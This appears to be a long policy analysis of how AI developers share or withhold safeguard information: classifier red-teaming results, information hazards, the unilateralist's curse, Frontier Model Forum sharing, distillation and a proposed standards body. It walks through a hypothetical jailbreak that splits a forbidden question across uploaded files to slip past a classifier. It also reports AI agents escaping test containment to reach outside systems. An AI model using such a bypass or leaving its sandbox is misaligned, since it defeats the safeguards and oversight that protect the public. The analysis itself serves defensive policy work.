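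The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design, or about one in 53,000, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, or one in 113,000. Four attacks on the older design drew answers to all eight questions, and red-teamers reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the new design did so, and it took 100 hours. A later version used much less computing power, and in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming no one found an attack on it that worked on all eight questions. Successful attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

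These numbers come from the company that built the system, and readers cannot tell from them how much the 2025 publication helped attackers. The older classifiers were guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released after the paper, so anyone attacking them could have read how they worked. The newer design was still unpublished when the red-teamers attacked it. Some of its advantage might therefore come from secrecy, though most of it probably comes from better design. Any developer could run a cleaner experiment by giving the design to one group of red-teamers and withholding it from another.

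Defenders did gain from the publications, and HaloGuard is the clearest example. They also gained from learning about the weaknesses in the 2025 design, but the company found those weaknesses through its own testing, so they are poor evidence for the "many eyes" theory that openness improves security because outsiders spot the faults. Here publication mainly spread a defence to other firms, which Swire's account of the open source case treats as a separate benefit.

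*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on decades of debate about secrecy in computer security and reaches a position close to Anthropic's practice. It accepts that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but warns that relying on secrecy gives a false sense of security and that closed systems tend to be less robust in the longer run. It reports that most security researchers favour disclosing in stages, with the public told eventually. Anthropic likewise published its classifiers' design but not the scores at which they fire. It also conceded in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, which is a reason to keep several layers and perhaps to leave one or two undescribed.

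### Six developers with invented numbers

As a made-up example, suppose six developers each face 100 attempts at misuse. Developer A has the best safeguard and blocks 95% of them, while the other five block 70%. A can keep its method private, publish it, or share it with only the other five. Publishing it would help attackers somewhat, so A's block rate would fall to 90%, but the other five would copy the method and their rates would rise to 85%.

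| What A does | Successes at A | Successes at the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 5 | 150 | 155 |
| Publishes | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Shares with the five | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Publishing doubles the successful attacks on A but still nearly halves the total. A's rate would have to fall to 20% before publishing did as much harm as not sharing the method at all. Closed sharing does slightly better than publishing, and its advantage may be larger than the table shows, because the table uses the same 85% rate for the five whether or not attackers can read the method. If secrecy raised their rates by five points, as it does A's, they would reach 90% under closed sharing and the total would fall to 55.

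The result changes if only A's model is capable enough to do the harm, because attempts on the other five then don't matter. Withholding and sharing both allow 5 successes, while publishing allows 10, so A has a good security reason not to publish. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model rests on a similar assumption. If the other models can do some harm, but less than A's, publishing still beats withholding with these figures unless a success against A does more than fifteen times the harm of a success elsewhere. A developer's lead in capability seldom lasts, so a design that A should withhold at launch may be worth publishing once other models catch up.

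Attackers may also move to whichever firm is weakest. If all 600 attempts go there, 180 succeed while A withholds. Publishing and sharing each cut that to 90, and the damage to A's own safeguard stops mattering because attackers have no reason to target A. But this depends on every firm adopting the method. If one of the other five does not, all the attempts go to that firm and 180 still succeed, whatever A does. Firms outside the group can also remain weak. Suppose a seventh developer also blocks 70% of attempts and is not included in the sharing. If attackers stay where they are, 100 attempts succeed under publishing and 110 under sharing. If they move, the figures are 105 and 210. *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* (Fisher, 2003) reports on a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. The attackers may well go to other companies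 instead.

The example also assumes that attempts are independent, which makes copying look better than it is. If six firms run the same design, one clever attack may work on all of them. Swire saw this danger in mass-market software and suggested that vendors ship many slightly different versions. Developers would get some of that variety anyway, because each has to write its own rules and train on its own data, but nobody knows how much protection it would give.

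Real attackers also try more than once. If each try is independent, someone with 50 tries has a 92% chance of getting past a filter that blocks 95% of attempts, and a more than 99% chance if it blocks 90%. The five points A loses by publishing therefore hardly matter against that attacker. They matter much more against someone with only five tries, whose chance of getting through rises from 23% to 41%. So secrecy about the classifier helps most when a firm closes suspicious accounts quickly, because this limits how many tries an attacker gets.

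Publishing performance figures also helps attackers if they can switch between firms. Suppose that firm A publishes nothing about its method but a regulator publishes every firm's blocking rate. Attackers who had spread their attempts evenly now know which firms are weakest, and successes rise from 155 to 180 until those firms improve. The increase is probably smaller in practice, since attackers can find a weak firm by trying each one. Publication also embarrasses weak firms into improving, which a confidential score would not do. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving each firm its own figure privately a few months before publishing it, so that the firm has time to improve. Security researchers commonly give software makers similar notice before publishing a flaw.

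## Information hazards inside safeguard materials

To train a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, a developer needs examples of the requests and answers it should block. Anyone who obtained a good set of those answers could get dangerous information without bypassing the classifier. A stronger classifier would not remove this risk, because the training examples themselves are dangerous.

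Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include a burglar learning when a family will be home, a firm copying a rival's methods and a film review giving away the ending, so it covers both trade secrets and security secrets. The term is more useful here in a narrower sense, for content that would help someone do harm even if every safeguard stayed intact. A working laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus is hazardous in this sense, but the score at which a classifier fires is not, because it is useful only against that classifier. The developer can also change the score if it leaks, while nobody can withdraw a leaked protocol.

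Three of Bostrom's categories matter most for safeguards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, since a skilled person may only need to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to ideas or data that are already public. A developer's safeguard files are, among other things, a list of the methods that experts fear most, which would save people who want to do harm a long search through the many methods available.

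### What redaction removes

Classifier training examples are the hardest material to share. A developer can publish the categories, the number of examples, how its staff wrote them, and many of the harmless examples in full. But another developer can't train a classifier on a description of the harmful examples, and a critic can't use one to check whether the labels are sensible. The Frontier Model Forum puts related data, used to improve a model's performance on a particular biology test, in its most private tier, which excludes even trusted expert networks. Its reasons are misuse, commercial sensitivity and unwanted attention, all of which also apply to a classifier's harmful examples.

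Threat models, which describe who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI system would help, are easier to share safely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and its sample threat model shows how much a developer can safely say. The sample describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. The reader learns why the developer tests for laboratory advice without learning a route to a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is similarly general about the risk that AI agents will plan and carry out work across several specialised biology tools. The Forum would share fully specified threat models only among trusted experts, and would keep the most severe ones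 mostly private. Without the full version, an outsider can't tell whether the developer's tests cover the steps that matter.

Developers can publish evaluation questions with the hazardous details redacted. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, the developer blacks out the pathogen, the trait under study and the steps of the answer. Readers can still see the kind of protocol the question asks for, the rough length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile of the test. OpenAI had already published partly redacted questions of this kind in 2024. Such redaction prevents biologists from checking whether the official answer is correct, or whether a student could find it in a textbook.

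Cyber questions often stop being hazardous, whereas a biological protocol may stay dangerous for decades. A task built around an unknown flaw in real software is dangerous until users install the fix, after which the developer can usually publish the task.

A list of what a safeguard blocks is harmless if it names only subjects. For example, Anthropic's list of the subjects that trigger Fable 5's fallback gives a would-be attacker no new information. But if a list explains why it includes an ordinary-looking technique, the explanation may show readers what the technique could be used for. However, anyone who disputes what the safeguard blocks needs that explanation.

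### When the argument for withholding works

A developer that refuses to publish such material relies on three claims:

1. The material would help somebody cause serious harm.
2. That person could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. The expected harm is greater than the benefit to the reviewers and other developers who would see it.

If all three are true, the developer should not publish. It may still have good reason to show the material to a few people.

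The first claim applies to less material than developers might suppose. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples of hazardous content detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where that information is not widely known. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, reserves the phrase "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply with little or no modification to threat public health, agriculture or national security on a broad scale. Many multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting would not meet that definition, but a complete, expert-checked answer of several pages might.

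Safeguard material can add to what is public even if every fact in it is already in a library. Experts who compile a test select the relevant facts, correct them and put them in order, which may help a novice more than any of the facts alone. A developer could estimate how much the material adds by giving a few non-specialists a fixed time to assemble the same content from public sources. If they mostly succeed, the material adds little. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A blacked-out name in an otherwise open list may therefore do more harm than a list that stops at broad categories.

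The third claim requires somebody to weigh the two sides. Atanda and colleagues want researchers to rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. A grid of the two ratings assigns the work to one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead, high-risk work may continue without publication of its methods or data, and in rare cases the institution stops the project. Researchers and their managers share the decision with an independent reviewer. RAND's biosecurity centre wrote the framework for its own research, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The ratings are largely guesses, since there are few known cases of misuse to check them against.

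Independent review is the part AI developers most need to copy. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company that decides alone whether its biology test is too dangerous to show also decides whether anyone else will find out if the test is bad.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several organisations hold the same dangerous information, a single release is enough to make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if every holder is careful and wants only the common good. Its historical example is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments were thought to know in the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because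 they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

In their model, a release has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each holder estimates it with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. With *N* independent holders, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84^*N*. The table compares this with the chance of publication when the holders vote and obey the majority.

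| Holders | Harmful release if each decides alone | Harmful release under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | Under 1% |

Adding holders improves the group's judgement if they vote on whether to publish, but worsens it if each decides alone. If they can't vote, perhaps because they don't know who the others are, each can require a higher estimate of the release's value before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad releases are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. In the example, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four holders publishes from 50% to about 9%.

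Giving every holder a veto creates the opposite problem, because one holder's misjudgment can block a release that should happen. If a release would be worth +1 and all five holders must agree to it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Developers would face this problem if they jointly built a set of biology questions and gave each contributor a veto over publication. Voting reduces the risk of both wrongful release and wrongful blocking.

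The unilateralist's curse applies only to information that several parties have. Developers that consult the same small circle of biosecurity experts probably hold overlapping threat models, but each company has its own training set. Developers that consult the same experts also tend to make the same mistakes, and the curse is weaker when errors aren't independent. The model also leaves out self-interest, and a company with commercial reasons for secrecy may already publish too little.

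Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle mixed support, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses that concession against the principle. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all agents acting alone, since those who know they are fallible can allow for it. That is correct, but it supports the higher threshold for acting alone, and a developer that has never counted the others who hold the same information won't know how high to set it.

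### Tests that outsiders cannot check

When developers withhold evaluations, a poor test may also go unnoticed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the STREAM standard to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave an example question from a chemical or biological test. Opus 4's report covered a private set of 33 questions on "bioweapons knowledge", but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

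Keeping a test private can make its flaws harder to find. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version was probably too easy to show the difference. OpenAI was not hiding this flaw, since it had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But SecureBio could find the improvement because it had the questions. If a private test had the same flaw, finding it would depend on the people to whom the developer had given access.

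Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave test questions out of their reports for fear of revealing sensitive details, or because future models might train on the questions and score higher as a result. Neither concern justifies showing no questions at all, since one redacted question reveals little and barely affects later scores. The study covers only three reports, from companies that were already among the more open. Reed and colleagues also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

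Secrecy does the most damage to claims that a model is safe. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has passed the danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most potentially harmful details and publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a sensible way to limit the hazard, because test questions and answers from a model that lacks the ability are less useful to an attacker. But public reports will become less informative as models become more dangerous, and heavy redaction may itself hint that a model has passed the threshold.

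### Redacted reports and outside readers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the public text is redacted and that the internal version contains more detail on proprietary information, on information that could help "threat actors", and on preliminary analyses. The notice lists these very different reasons together, so readers can't tell from it alone why any particular passage is missing. A developer could easily fix this by marking each gap with its reason.

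The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has separate sections on redactions and on external review of the company's risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, so the staff who wrote the report no longer make the whole decision.

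Government institutes can review sensitive details that developers withhold from the public. Under the STREAM standard, a developer may omit such details from its report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a national AI safety or security institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Several developers already share many evaluation details with such institutes. A statement that the institute has seen the test questions is much weaker than one adding that a model that fails them would be unlikely to help a novice. STREAM applies to chemical and biological tests, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

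### Vetted access in biosecurity

Vetted access lets outsiders obtain hazardous material after somebody has checked who they are and why they want it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a scheme its researchers set up while preparing a paper for publication. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which handles the requests. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each case, so Microsoft doesn't decide alone who counts as legitimate. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software, so a researcher who needs only a summary doesn't have to receive the software.

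*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the idea to the tools themselves. It ties the tier of access to the risk of the tool and asks those who run the tools to balance security against fairness. Fairness matters because vetting by affiliation favours people at well-known universities, and a capable scientist at a small institute in a poor country may struggle to prove her ability.

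A scheme like Microsoft's could hold a classifier's constitution, its harder training examples and the questions from private biology tests. University biologists could then check the answer keys, and safety researchers could look for the kind of over-blocking Okonkwo and colleagues ran into. The committee couldn't recover a leaked copy, so very few people could have access to the most hazardous items, perhaps on a computer that reviewers can use but not copy from. Developers already exchange some material of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions evaluation datasets among its resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve good or bad ends. A committee would easily recognise another developer's safety team as legitimate, but a company might still be reluctant to give its training data to a competitor's team.

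## Closed sharing among competitors through the Frontier Model Forum

Six frontier developers have a standing arrangement, made through the Frontier Model Forum, to warn one another about attacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. A company that would never give a rival its training data may still be willing to share such warnings. The arrangement is the industry's clearest example of closed sharing, in which a defined group exchanges information, keeps it confidential and limits what members may do with it.

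### What the six members agreed

Amazon and Meta later joined the four founders, and in March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It had also tested briefings based on material its members were publishing, alerting researchers at the other firms to several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

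The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control.

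It also limits what recipients may do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security.

The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders know it only from the Forum's descriptions, which don't specify whether a member must ever share anything, how quickly it must do so, or what happens if it misuses what it receives. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that every member was party to a "voluntary" side agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). "Voluntary" could mean that the firms chose to sign, that each act of sharing is optional, or both.

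### One vulnerability, from firm A to firm B

In a hypothetical case, Firm A's red-teamers discover that its misuse classifier checks each uploaded file separately. If a user splits a forbidden question between two files, neither looks dangerous, and the model puts the question back together and answers it.

Firm A has to decide what kind of event this is, because the issue brief distinguishes three activities that people often lump together. Information sharing is ongoing and needs no event to trigger it. Incident reporting is formally notifying a government authority after an event that meets defined criteria, usually because it is required by law. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, which the firm's own staff mostly do under time pressure, sometimes with outside lawyers or forensic specialists.

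Nobody outside firm A has used the split-file trick, so there is nothing to contain and probably nothing to report. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits such near misses better than compulsory reporting does. If A's logs showed that a customer had already used the trick to get help with a pathogen, A would have to close the account and block the trick immediately, and might have to report the incident to the authorities. It could still warn the other members about the flaw. The Forum would have no part in the report to the authorities. It describes itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency.

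The Forum also warns against rules that automatically create a duty to report any flaw a firm shares, because firms would then share less. This is plausible, since a firm's lawyers would want to read every warning before it went out. But without such a duty, the authorities may never hear of a near miss that several firms know about.

Firm A writes up the flaw and sends it to the other members with some sample prompts. Firm B tries 200 versions of the trick on its own model, and 60 of them work. The table shows what B could then do under each of the nine permitted uses.

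| Permitted use | What firm B could do with A's finding |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessments | Try the trick on all its own products |
| Safeguards | Add split-file examples to its classifier's training data |
| Safe development of models | Generate artificial examples and train the main model to refuse them |
| Model evaluations | Make the trick part of its regular red-team tests |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that upload many fragments |
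| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people using the trick, if A has sent traces of them |
| Incident response | Write a procedure for the day a customer uses it |
| Safety research | Study why models can join fragments that classifiers miss |
| Safety guidance development | Change its internal rules on testing before it launches a new upload feature |

B may use the warning only for safety and security, so it may not tell A's customers that A's product is vulnerable. After retraining its classifier, B runs the 200 versions again and only 6 work. An attacker whom A has shut out can no longer simply use the same trick on B, which probably helps B more than anything it could have learned from a paper published months later.

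Suppose instead that A repaired the flaw by rebuilding its classifier to read all the files in a conversation together, and that only 1 of the 200 versions now works on A's system. B's repair lets through six times as many, but B has passed its own test and has no reason to think a better repair exists. A might tell B about its repair, but the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and a repair is none of these. Members may use shared information for safeguards, but safeguards aren't on the list of what the agreement covers.

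Each time a firm reports a flaw, it gives away a little about how its safeguard works. From firm A's description of its flaw, for example, firm B learned that A's old classifier read files one at a time. This is a reason to share a flaw only after fixing it, but the delay leaves other firms exposed.

### The Forum's account of the first year

In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year. Its members had shared all three kinds of information, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The mention of protocols suggests that firms sometimes also share how they address flaws. The May brief credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

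These claims come from the Forum itself, which has an obvious interest in its programme looking useful. It gives no examples of an improvement, no count of the flaws shared and no outside check. The claims may well be true, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model is often worth trying on another's. The Forum could support them by publishing figures such as how many flaws members shared in a year, how many of these also affected a second firm, and how long that firm typically took to fix them. These figures would be of little help to attackers.

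The Forum says it used the agreement to develop its resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which include "emerging practice" documents on model outputs. These documents are the most promising product for spreading good practice. They presumably set out which of these prompts a model should answer, and how fully. Anthropic writes similar guidance into a classifier's constitution, so six companies may now have a common text on one of the hardest parts of safeguard design. In February the Forum hoped to say more about these resources later in the year.

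The Forum also intends to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. It wants to host and distribute safety tools, including some too sensitive to publish, and says the aim is to raise the baseline of safety knowledge across the industry.

Expanding the membership is awkward because the brief describes sharing as dependent on trust and reciprocity, with every participant contributing to a pool and drawing from it. The companies that would gain most from joining have weak safeguards and small red teams, so they have the least to contribute. Admitting members based on their contributions will tend to exclude the firms whose safeguards attackers can most easily defeat. The planned pilot will test whether the six companies are willing to share more than they receive.

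### Sharing against distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members were using the Forum to counter a threat to their income from rivals' distillation of their models. Distillation means training a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model, which usually costs much less than training from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is about rivals who collect answers from a company's model in breach of its terms of service.

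OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Forum to detect such harvesting, especially from China, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, Anthropic had named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as involved in the practice.

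It is debatable whether distillation belongs under a safety agreement. According to the story, which cites an anonymous person describing US officials' findings, distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. Companies losing that much would want to stop it even if it posed no safety risk. The agreement defines threats to include "unauthorized access", but it is unclear whether that covers a paying customer who breaks the terms of service.

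The safety argument is also sound. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities to the student without its safeguards. If the student's maker then releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities without restriction. A distilled copy of Fable 5, for example, would lack the biology classifier. Blocking distillation therefore serves both safety and commercial purposes, and outsiders cannot separate the two. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export control law lets firms share, and added that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable". This suggests that the members' lawyers are unsure how much the firms can share.

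The case shows that rivals cooperate readily against a shared threat. A cheap imitation built from OpenAI's answers undercuts Anthropic and Google too, so none of the three gains by keeping quiet about a suspicious account. A precise classifier, however, wins customers for its owner as long as the others don't have it. Forum members are therefore likely to share a lot about common threats and much less about the methods that set them apart, and the agreement divides information the same way.

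Sharing has not ended the problem. Five months later, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that American companies were still raising it with the government. According to the report, direct harvesting may be simple to stop, but some developers buy conversations from third parties. These buyers may never open an account with the company whose model they are copying, so a shared list of suspicious accounts would not identify them.

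### What spreads and what doesn't

Firm B gets limited information through the Forum on the five levels of detail for firm A's safeguards. B could already learn from A's publications that A has a classifier, and what type. A flaw report may include how often an attack worked, which is a small piece of measured performance. B learns about the design only where a flaw exposes it or a member volunteers it. B hardly needs A's operating settings. The Forum is therefore a good way for members to learn what has gone wrong, but they learn little through it about which of them has the best defence or how that defence works.

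Some safeguards also don't fit the categories well. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents escaped their containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that models under test had reached outside systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both incidents. The finding that agents will leave a poorly secured test environment belongs under capabilities of concern, which include model autonomy. Instructions for securing that environment are harder to place because they concern the company's network more than its model. Outsiders can't tell whether either firm warned the other, or whether a warning would have helped.

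More than a year after signing the agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic show little sign of converging in how they run one visible safeguard. Both members restrict their strongest cyber abilities to users whose identity they have checked, but Biometric Update reports that each still sets its own criteria for who qualifies and when to suspend access. They may have good reasons to differ, and a common standard for trusted users was never among the agreement's stated aims.

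The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also treats shared practice as something still to be built. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out how it would work with developers to establish best practice that might later inform formal standards. The institute thinks rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. This is only weak evidence about the Forum, because the institute is mostly concerned with new problems that no agreement from early 2025 could have solved.

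Non-members can object that the Forum's closed sharing leaves them uninformed. TechCentral's July article on a plan for industry standards, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum. However, at least six of the twelve companies with published safety policies are also outside it. If one of them suffered a split-file attack, it might never have heard of the technique, even though six competitors had known about it for months, and it would be unfair to judge that company by what the members know.

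A member would have less excuse if it ignored a warning. If B received A's warning, did nothing and then suffered the attack, most people would think it had fallen short. But only the other members and the Forum would know about the warning. They have promised confidentiality, and they might be reluctant to embarrass a firm whose warnings they want to keep receiving. A regulator with power to demand B's records could find the warning if it knew to ask. Making such warnings easy to discover would discourage firms from sending or accepting them, but while they stay hidden, no one outside can hold a member accountable for ignoring them. The brief clearly favors protecting the exchange.

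The events around Fable 5 show how closed sharing can do harm. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported bypass of a safeguard. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The agreement among Forum members covers bypasses of this kind, and the members were in the best position to find out whether the same method worked on other companies' models. If it did, suspending only Anthropic's models would have done little for security. It is not public whether the members found out or whether anyone told the government.

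### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members now want a separate body to write standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026 as an organisation similar to FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers under government oversight. Under the proposal, as TechCentral describes it, the laboratories would pay for the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

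The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had been discussing a standards body for some time. OpenAI confirmed the talks two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

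Accounts conflict over the government's part in the group. Hassabis wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without it. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in Chinese, is the fullest retelling of that report. It explains that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has described industry standards as a complement to mandatory federal safeguards, in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

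These reports describe a planned body that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September, their working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, some of whom had not yet been approached. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the name is tentative, that the body's enforcement powers have not been set out, and that her publication had not independently verified the story.

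The Authority is separate from the White House's AI accord, whose signatories include Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as the three laboratories. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies agreed under the accord to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. Those deadlines don't show whether the Authority has opened.

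If it does open, it would take on work that the Forum's agreement leaves out. 李 lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, a scheme for certifying auditors, and guidance on how laboratories should carry out their existing safety commitments. The guidance matters most for safeguards. If a developer has promised "strong safeguards against biological misuse", someone has to define "strong" before anyone can judge whether the developer has kept the promise. The definition could be a benchmark, such as a maximum miss rate on a common set of test requests, and publishing it would not bind developers to a particular design.

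Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects that a few firms would write the rules for everybody. His objection is strongest if the standards grow out of methods that only the three laboratories know, because competitors would then have to meet requirements they couldn't see. It is weaker if the Authority publishes performance levels that any developer can test itself against, though even these could be set so high that only rich companies can afford to meet them.

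The Authority's membership would differ from the Forum's. 李 reports that Meta, a Forum member, would probably be outside the first round of assessments, as would many developers of open models. They could be included later if their models reached a threshold that the Authority would set. The working group has also not decided whether to run tests itself, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work but may not have the resources to do it all. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding one. Meserole had told Congress in June that policymakers should build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. His argument doesn't count directly against the Authority, because writing standards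 is a different job from passing on warnings.

### Laboratories testing each other's models

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. This would be a more direct way of learning about each other's safeguards. Each company would get access through the programming interface, and neither would keep the test data. The Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* attributes the story to The Information. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) stresses that the companies had not presented the deal as complete and that its terms might change.

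Such a deal would provide measurements of performance, which the Forum's categories mostly leave out. Anthropic's testers could put the same 500 dangerous questions to Claude and to GPT-6 Astra and count how many each system answers, a like-for-like comparison that the companies' published figures don't allow. Okonkwo and colleagues did something similar for harmless medical questions with ordinary access, but a rival laboratory employs people who know which answers would really help an attacker, and a contract would protect it from being cut off for breaking the terms of service.

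The testers would see only how the system behaves from the outside. Anthropic might find that OpenAI's model stops more biology requests than its own without learning why, although it could at least infer from a large gap that a better method exists. Firm B did not know this when it settled for its weaker repair. The ban on keeping data could weaken this benefit if it covers scores as well as conversations, because neither company could track whether the other was improving.

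Competitors have a reason to test each other thoroughly, since each would like to find the other's faults. But a contract between two companies also tempts each to go easy, because a company that writes a harsh report can expect one in return. Nuclear operators, who inspect each other's plants in confidence, have faced the same temptation. Unless the two companies agreed to publish, the testing would reveal a good safeguard to only one more company, and the Forum's other four members would learn of it only if someone told them.

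## Competition law and what rivals may tell each other

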